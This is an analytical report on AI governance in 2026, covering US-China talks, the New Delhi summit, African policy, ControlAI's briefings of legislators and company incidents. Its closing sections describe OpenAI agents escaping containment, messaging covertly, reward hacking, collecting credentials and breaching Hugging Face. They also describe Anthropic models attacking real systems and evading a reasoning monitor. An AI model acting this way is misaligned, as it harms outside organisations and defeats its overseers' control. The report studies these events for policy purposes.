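*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in one term. The White House called the new forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence" for the whole technology. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use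 his term. Someone who knew only the research meaning of the term could conclude that the two powers had started negotiating about machines far cleverer than people, when they had agreed to talk about AI in general.

Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a government would often have to report an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies to its main rival, and without an agreed threshold it could always decide that the incident was too small to mention.

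Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and he was reluctant to add new guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted this with what Trump's officials were discussing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods could be more useful than the alerts for dealing with loss of control, since an alert comes after something has gone wrong.

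The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the "safety risks" of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he warned of "security risks", presumably a translation of the same Chinese phrase. Trump said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but opposed any global regulation that might stifle it.

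Bessent was more definite the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and in the same sentence that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Both versions go well beyond the Lima promise about nuclear weapons, but the first is much broader, since it would also cover smaller decisions such as a drone choosing a single target. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the agreement. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

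Beijing and Washington can both easily endorse the principle of human control. It fits Beijing's long-standing wish to keep technology under political control, and it requires no new regulator in Washington. But it does not address alignment. An officer with the final say may still approve a bad recommendation if the system has learned the wrong aim and the officer can't tell.

### New Delhi

Most countries have no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing, and many of their governments complain instead that they don't have enough AI. India made this the theme when it hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series in February 2026, the first in a developing country. After "safety" at Bletchley and "action" in Paris, India chose "impact" for the title and organised the programme around people, planet and progress. One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

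About ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including China, the United States and Britain. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris. The text is mainly about spreading AI's benefits through affordable computing power, shared data and models, training, and uses in health, farming and education. It treats security and trust as conditions for wider use, favours voluntary measures, and does not discuss loss of control. The second edition of Bengio's report, which does discuss it, had come out earlier that month.

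Washington probably found the declaration easier to accept because it required so little of AI developers. India's priorities were reasonable, since a farmer who cannot get advice in her own language has a real problem now, and the Bletchley summit had done nothing about it. But the summits had begun as the only regular meeting where leaders discussed the most extreme risks, and by New Delhi these were a small part of the programme.

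### What African governments say

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined how African governments weigh AI's promise against its dangers. They read 35 public statements, including speeches and press releases, issued by ten countries and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each document by hand because there were too few for software to classify reliably. For strategies, they recorded the tone, the emphasis on development, the attention to safety, and how specific the plans were about institutions and enforcement. They sorted speakers into "Development Champions", "Governance Advocates" and "Strategic Balancers", who combine the first two approaches.

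All fourteen strategies were rated high on development. Their safety ratings ranged from low, in six countries including Egypt and Senegal, to high, in Nigeria and Morocco. Leaders' speeches were often less cautious than the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium to high on safety, but its speeches were rated low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". South Africa was an exception, with somewhat more about safety in its speeches than in its strategy.

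A government can rate highly for safety without worrying about loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems with misaligned goals. Nearly everything they found was about proximate risks. Kenya's strategy discusses lost jobs and the power of technology platforms, and Nigeria's has a formal method for assessing risks. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that proximate risks get more attention because disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and can be covered by the kinds of laws governments already know how to write.

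Morocco is the only country whose speeches rated higher on safety than on development. Iluobe and Selvan say it has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI, but they neither quote its documents nor say which risks it named, so it is unclear whether loss of control is one of them. They also conclude that existing policies seem not to address structural risks at all, which is hard to reconcile with what they say about Morocco.

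Their ratings depend on two people's judgement, and they left out some material because of language, which could matter because African governments work in Arabic, French and Portuguese as well as English. But they looked only at countries active enough to have documents to review, and most African states have no AI strategy. Attention to advanced risks is probably even lower in the countries they didn't review.

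### Is loss of control a rich country's worry?

The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people there lack electricity. On this view, AI safety can wait until governments have met more basic needs. The argument is strongest for the risk of losing control of AI systems. Experts disagree about that danger, and a country with too few doctors and engineers has better uses for its few AI specialists than working on it in systems the country doesn't build and can't inspect.

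Iluobe and Selvan reply that the harms are already happening. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tension. They add that large technology companies influence which problems governments see as urgent, so African governments' neglect of safety is not purely their own choice. Both points are good reasons to take disinformation seriously now, but they don't show that a poor country should spend anything on preventing loss of control of AI.

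Their argument about borders is relevant to it. If a system built in California or Hangzhou escaped its developer's control and copied itself across the internet, Zambia would not be safer for having no AI industry, and it might have fewer people able to protect its banks and power grid. No national parliament can manage such a risk alone. The rules are also taking shape now, mostly without African governments. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI institutes, and tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African conditions.

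This gives every government a stake in the problem but very little power over it. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, so its governments can't slow global development by slowing their own. With fairly little effort, they can ask for a place in the bodies that test models and for prompt warning when something goes wrong. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would not give them that warning, because it connects only Washington and Beijing.

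## Briefing legislators and officials in person

Presidents have whole departments to advise them on AI, but a British MP usually has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has been briefing such legislators one at a time since late 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that at least four in five of the politicians ControlAI met knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. The campaign is probably the best-documented attempt to explain loss of control to politicians in person, although ControlAI and its allies wrote most of the documents.

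### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, first approached those who had already shown an interest in AI. That was slow, so the team began writing to others without an introduction and sent reminders until they replied. Nobody was angry about the reminders, and some were grateful. Two staff usually went to each meeting, which lasted about 45 minutes. They asked the politician to support a public statement and to suggest a colleague who might want a briefing.

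The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but doesn't mention a ban.

García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first supporters were the hardest to win because taking a stand alone seemed risky. Once 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues. ControlAI then encouraged supporters to speak publicly and use their powers in Parliament. After one politician interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez started bringing up practical steps earlier.

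### What the team says works

García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how and a campaigner has little authority to answer. Instead, the team first hands over the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 with its list of signatories, so that the listener knows the warning doesn't come only from a stranger before hearing the explanation. Some readers are struck to find Bill Gates on the list.

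The team also found these materials useful:

- official warnings, including Peter Kyle's speech in Munich, where he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", which was much blunter than his press release
- a YouGov poll for ControlAI, in which 87% of people in Britain wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release
- newspaper articles about AI risk, which politicians often asked to keep
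- a two-minute video by the testing group Apollo Research about experiments in which models schemed

García Martínez wanted politicians to leave with lines they could repeat. One was "AI is grown, not built", which fairly summarizes how training differs from ordinary programming. Another was Dario Amodei's remark on a podcast that people understand "maybe" 3% of how AI systems work. Amodei was guessing, but people could easily remember the figure as a measurement.

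The team also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. The comparison is easy to grasp, but nobody can test what aims a model has learned as reliably as engineers can test whether a bridge will hold. A rule that developers must prove a superintelligent system safe would therefore be a ban in practice, at least for now. A politician who thinks AI needs the same rules as bridges may not realise this.

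Some listeners suspected company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. The team replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees had been willing to give up valuable shares to do the same. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A politician assumed a company's board would stop anything dangerous. Others thought a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, much as the US Chamber of Commerce had in 2016. García Martínez answers, correctly, that a system would only need to work out that its developers' plan did not serve its goals.

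### What the 48.5% measures

Nearly all the totals come from ControlAI. Its chief executive published some (Miotti, 2026), and lgonza and a co-author compiled others in an Effective Altruism Forum post.

| Date | Briefings | British supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 British parliamentarians | About a third of those briefed | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians in several countries | Over 110 | Miotti |
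| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in several countries, and over 90 US congressional offices | Not given | Miotti |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings in Britain | 125 | lgonza |

The forum post also gives the campaign's best-known result, that about 48.5% of politicians sign after a meeting. The post is only loosely independent of ControlAI. Its writers disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. They also disclose that ControlAI supplied data and had the chance to comment on a draft.

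They calculated the rate as the share of politicians who went on to sign, among those who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. They excluded anyone who signed by email or before the meeting. They gave no raw counts, but García Martínez's figures allow a rough estimate. By February 2026 the team had given 126 first briefings directly to parliamentarians, and 48.5% of 126 is about 61. The campaign had over 100 supporters by then, so perhaps two in five had signed without a briefing. Colleagues or constituents may have persuaded them instead.

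The rate also excludes everyone who ignored the emails or turned down a meeting. Suppose the team writes to 1,000 politicians, 150 accept and 73 sign. Then 49% of the politicians it met signed, but only 7% of those it approached. Politicians who accept are probably more interested in AI, or have more worried constituents, than those who refuse, so the rate is a poor guide to how the others would respond. The team also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 73 would have signed after reading a letter instead.

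The rate had been one in three in May 2025. Either the later briefings were much more successful, helped by a growing list of signatories, or some of the people briefed early signed months later.

lgonza and the co-author rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British political history. That is a little generous. They count sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for support to September. They also say ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts, yet Connor Leahy, who now leads its American work, had addressed the House of Lords about extinction in 2023, according to Miotti. One of their own comparisons, the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had roughly 46. But the Pledge had a famous cause and well-connected leaders. For about three people working on a subject few politicians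 knew, 125 names is impressive.

### Signing is easier than legislating

Labour had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, as the House of Lords Library told peers in a briefing. A Labour MP who signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* was therefore asking the government for something the MP had already campaigned on. The statement mentions extinction only when reporting what others have said. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, is listed as a supporter, but when he spoke in the Lords in January 2026 he asked for an agreed definition of general AI and better global coordination rather than a ban.

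Most supporters have also said little in public. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, counts 21 public declarations in Britain that mention extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence, all by politicians whom ControlAI had briefed. The campaign had 120 supporters at the time.

Ministers decide most of what becomes law, and lgonza and a co-author found that they had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. MPs' signatures can still lead to legislation. Friends of the Earth launched a campaign for a climate law in 2005, 412 MPs signed a motion supporting it, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. But the signatories made up almost two-thirds of the House of Commons, and about 200,000 people had written to their MPs.

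### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a short debate on whether advanced AI would stay controllable. He thanked ControlAI for help with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban.

Politicians repeated the team's lines. Baroness Foster told the Lords that AI systems were "grown", and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3%. Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Some claims became less precise when repeated. Fairfax said Amodei put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25%. In 2023 Amodei had given that range for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which need not mean extinction.

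The Lords Library's paper had given peers a more balanced account. It explained misalignment, and both active and passive loss of control, in a few paragraphs. It also said experts agreed that current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. In the debate, peers barely mentioned that experts agreed about current systems.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, said existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass". This is a good objection, since a company could lose control of a model before releasing it.

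Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026) records much more disagreement this time. Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium. Strasburger described misaligned systems as ones whose goals "have been changed", although a system can learn the wrong goal from the start. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, the Oxford engineer who had doubted long-term forecasts in 2023, called a moratorium unenforceable.

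Lord Markham worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West held back. He thought doing so would take fewer resources than building a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide. That seems doubtful, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. Goldsmith had pointed out in the first debate that few machines can make such chips, which could give governments a way to monitor development.

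Some of the doubters still wanted new duties for companies. Tarassenko asked for a consultation on legally requiring companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, and Neville-Jones wanted researchers to tell the government what they were working on. These requests are closer to ControlAI's statement than to the ban it proposes. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, praised the institute's work on control but would not speculate about legislation.

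### The "kill switch" amendment and the bill

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a threat of large-scale damage to critical infrastructure. By early May the Commons had not considered it.

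ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that could endanger national security on its own, evade human oversight and "upend international stability". Researchers usually define it by how a system's abilities compare with people's. Under the amendment's definition, a system that outperformed everyone at everything but stayed under control would not count. This may be a sensible way to target the harm, but it makes superintelligence dangerous by definition, even though experts disagree about whether anyone could control it.

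That September Sobel introduced a full bill, also drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence, with fines or prison for offenders. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The letter is a better measure of how many politicians want a ban than the original statement.

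### Hearings in Ottawa

ControlAI had only one staff member in Canada, who had never worked in policy. Miotti and colleagues report that this person briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI testified about the risk of human extinction to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti did so in March 2026. Leahy addressed a Senate committee in April.

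ControlAI credits its briefings for a series of hearings. The committees may have had other reasons too, but ControlAI's staff had met many of the people who could request hearings. In a hearing, unlike a private briefing, legislators can question witnesses on the record and compare their answers. This works best when the witnesses disagree, but those ControlAI lists include a former OpenAI researcher, the head of MIRI and Max Tegmark, all of whom were worried about human extinction.

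Meetings were not especially hard to get in the United States either, at least with staff. Orpheus and hath report in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that Orpheus alone had 50 to 70 meetings in two months of 2023. ControlAI, with about one person doing the work, briefed 18 members of Congress and over 90 offices in five months.

### A commissioned report and a story

Two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing American officials in 2021 through their company, Gladstone AI. They told Time that many officials agreed the risks were serious but thought another department should deal with them. A State Department office responsible for preventing weapons proliferation eventually commissioned a report, which Gladstone published in March 2024 after speaking to more than 200 people. The report warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level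 threat to the human species".

Gladstone's report covered both weapons and loss of control. It proposed that the government limit the computing power used to train a model, require permission to exceed that limit, and consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. Congress passed no such law. The State Department had commissioned the report but was not bound by its proposals, and the report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views. News stories about a report "commissioned by the US government" could easily give the impression that the government had reached these conclusions itself.

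"AI 2027", published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, had no official sponsor but reached a more senior reader. It tells the story of an American company that automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one ending, the company trusts a misaligned system, which eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, people slow down and keep control, but only a small group holds power.

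JD Vance said in a New York Times interview in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. AI 2027 had shown him, through a month-by-month story, how recursive self-improvement might work, which few speeches or declarations had explained. But in the story the race with China leads to the bad ending, while Vance treated the race as a reason stopping might be impossible. Two months later, the administration's action plan put winning the race first. A detailed story can make one possible future seem more likely than it is, even when it includes caveats about uncertainty.

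### Exercises and demonstrations

Crisis exercises have officials act out such a story. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, participants act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. In a 2024 paper on 43 sessions, its organisers reported that players often raced one another and struggled to cooperate. The facilitators based this on their own observations and did not test whether the game changed what players believed or did afterwards. RAND, an American think tank, has run exercises in which players take the roles of senior US officials during an AI crisis.

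On 22 April 2026, researchers showed members of the US House of Representatives what leading AI models would do with their safeguards removed. AESOP Academy (2026) reports that the models readily gave instructions for bombs and cyberattacks. The demonstration gave members strong evidence about misuse but none about loss of control, because the models were doing what the researchers asked.

At a House roundtable a week earlier, members had raised a wide range of fears with little prompting from a demonstration. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, mentions sensitive government data, pornographic images of real people, and AI that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. If a briefer talks only about "AI risk", each member could think of a different risk.

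None of these methods has a published success rate like ControlAI's, which is based on counting signatures. Such a rate would be hard to produce, because it is difficult to count the officials who handle a real emergency better thanks to an exercise.

### Who pays for the advisers

An adviser may stay in an office for a year, much longer than a briefing lasts. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, placed the fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. That December Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to draft Biden's executive order.

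Critics objected that a rich couple could decide which concerns about AI had staff working on them in Washington. They thought the network favoured extreme risks over discrimination and copyright, and supported licensing that might protect the leading companies. The foundation had given one of those companies, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in another, Anthropic.

Horizon replied that its fellows worked for the offices that hosted them and that it did not promote particular policies. Since 1973, Congress has also accepted fellows paid for by scientific societies, because it has few specialists of its own. Without outside fellows, members may depend more on companies. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute objects to the industry teaching Congress about AI. She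 argues that executives encourage the belief that AI is too difficult for lawmakers to understand, which leaves decisions to the companies.

Congress needs the expertise, but Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer the critics. Fellows can bring in the priorities of the people who selected them without instructions from a donor. Such influence seems to have had limits, since most of the executive order dealt with harm that was already happening. But the order's reporting duty for very large models matched what many researchers worried about loss of control had wanted. More sources of funding, including public money, would reduce the problem without losing the specialists.

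### "Extinction" or something milder

More than 100 politicians signed ControlAI's statement, although the staffers and MPs who first saw it told the team that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. Miotti and colleagues argue from this that most politicians have never heard the concern in plain terms, and that experts who soften it make it sound less urgent than they believe it to be. They also think that vague unease about AI leads to weak laws.

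The signatures show that some politicians will sign a statement containing the word, but not that the word helps, because ControlAI did not offer other politicians a milder statement for comparison. Tests on the public suggest that it doesn't help, since existential risk was the least effective of the messages that Trippenbach and colleagues tried. But those participants read short messages, while a politician in a briefing has most of an hour to ask questions.

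Mild language could also work. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Fairfax put McCallum's warning in the formal question for the first Lords debate and raised extinction only in his speech. McCallum's job probably mattered more than his wording, but ministers could not easily dismiss a cautious warning from the head of MI5.

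On LessWrong, a critic accused ControlAI's leaders of deceptively blurring the risk of extinction with other issues. Miotti denied it and listed years of public statements about extinction. The group's message changes with the audience, though less than the critic suggests. Its briefings start with extinction, while the amendment and the bill it helped to write for Parliament define superintelligence as a threat to national security. A court could more easily decide whether a system threatens critical infrastructure than whether it might end humanity.

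## Incidents and warnings from inside the companies, 2026

In 2026, AI companies did more than any campaign group to draw leaders' attention back to the risk of losing control of AI, at first by accident. Over the summer, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In September, some of the companies' researchers and chief executives said publicly that AI development was moving too fast.

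### A spring of worry about cyberattacks

Governments were already nervous about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. They worried mostly about misuse, since thieves could use the model to find flaws in a bank's software just as the bank's defenders could. Anthropic had also noticed that the model itself sometimes acted recklessly to finish a task, for instance by searching for users' login details. The G7 discussed AI at its meeting in Evian, France.

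In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

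The framework and the export controls covered models that companies had released or were about to release. But the model behind the worst incident of the summer was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release, so officials could have examined every new public model and still missed it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

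OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but at first explained little. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions two days after the admission. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The test measured whether the agents could exploit software flaws, and they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But during training in May, agents had already found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service and to get online through it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Staff repaired the service, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted the tests, but the agents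 were in contact again within days.

Some of them then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. They took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

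### Misalignment and poor containment

OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own precautions. It identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals.

The difficulty of the tasks helps explain why the agents went so far. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

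Some agents recognised that they had no permission. One paused for this reason until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and one called what it saw "clearly unethical". A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The models could evidently tell right from wrong some of the time, but this did not reliably control their actions.

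The incident also bears on instrumental convergence, the disputed third step of the argument for worrying. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group, which is a small-scale form of seeking power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder rebuilt its access whenever Hugging Face's defenders closed a route. Nobody had asked the agents to do either. This is better evidence than any of the staged shutdown experiments, because nobody arranged the situation to produce it. But David Thorstad's main objection still stands, because gathering passwords to pass a test is very different from trying to disempower humanity, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents wanted anything beyond passing the test and helping each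 other.

OpenAI's precautions were poor in ways that had little to do with the models' aims. It ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. In later tests of the same kind, those safeguards reduced the rate at which a model attacked the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, but it seems likely that staff would have had some warning.

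Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. A government that wants to prevent another incident can ask for isolated test systems and constant monitoring now, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model won't exploit a security weakness it finds.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the one in Bengio's 2026 report, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the model away. The EU's code of practice does not require the loss to be hard to reverse, and for at least a week OpenAI was not reliably directing its own agents. OpenAI also came close to accidentally running a fully realistic test of whether AI can escape, which Uuk and colleagues had doubted anyone could do responsibly.

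### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open, so the models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out.

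Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems before it was taken down about an hour later. An unreleased research model broke into one company's systems but stopped when it worked out that they were real.

Anthropic first concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had believed they were in an exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that conclusion and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

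The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The investigators also showed the original evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model that had not worked on the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic called the original model's reasoning biased because it had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and also found that it had been reckless.

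The investigation weakens poor containment as an excuse, but it also limits what can be concluded from the incidents. Each model worked alone and kept to the task it had been given, and none tried to hide its actions. Anthropic is probably right that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all the incidents. In a simulation of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is better but not reassuring.

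Anthropic tried out a new system that checks models' reasoning for dangerous behaviour. The system missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, which should worry anyone who hopes to rely on monitoring.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model still took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the testers intended the model to have access, its behaviour is harder to blame on an open connection.

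Anthropic's change of mind also shows how hard it was to brief a politician that summer. An adviser who summarised the July post accurately would have told a minister that the tests were badly set up, and by late September would have had to add that the models were misaligned. The number of known cases also kept changing. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling records for METR, the outside group it had asked to investigate. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software. In mid-September, the two companies disclosed six more cases after Reuters and others reported that the problem was wider than the companies had said.

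### Ten days in September

On 3 September OpenAI launched a new model, Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era," Brockman told reporters, referring to artificial general intelligence. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the company had admitted moments earlier that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems. It quotes a milder remark from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As models get more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder." Not knowing everything a model can do is different from being unable to control it, though each makes the other worse. OpenAI released Astra immediately. It had put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold after the July incident, so it was being more careful with some future models than with Astra.

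Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached far more people than any of the summit declarations had, more than 100 million overnight according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

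Coxon's argument was more careful than the slogan. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should be making this decision alone.

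Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it against past cases. His statement that Anthropic did not yet have a plan is better evidence, because he runs the work and would know if one existed.

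In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. It did not say that anyone should slow down yet.

On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a group of agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

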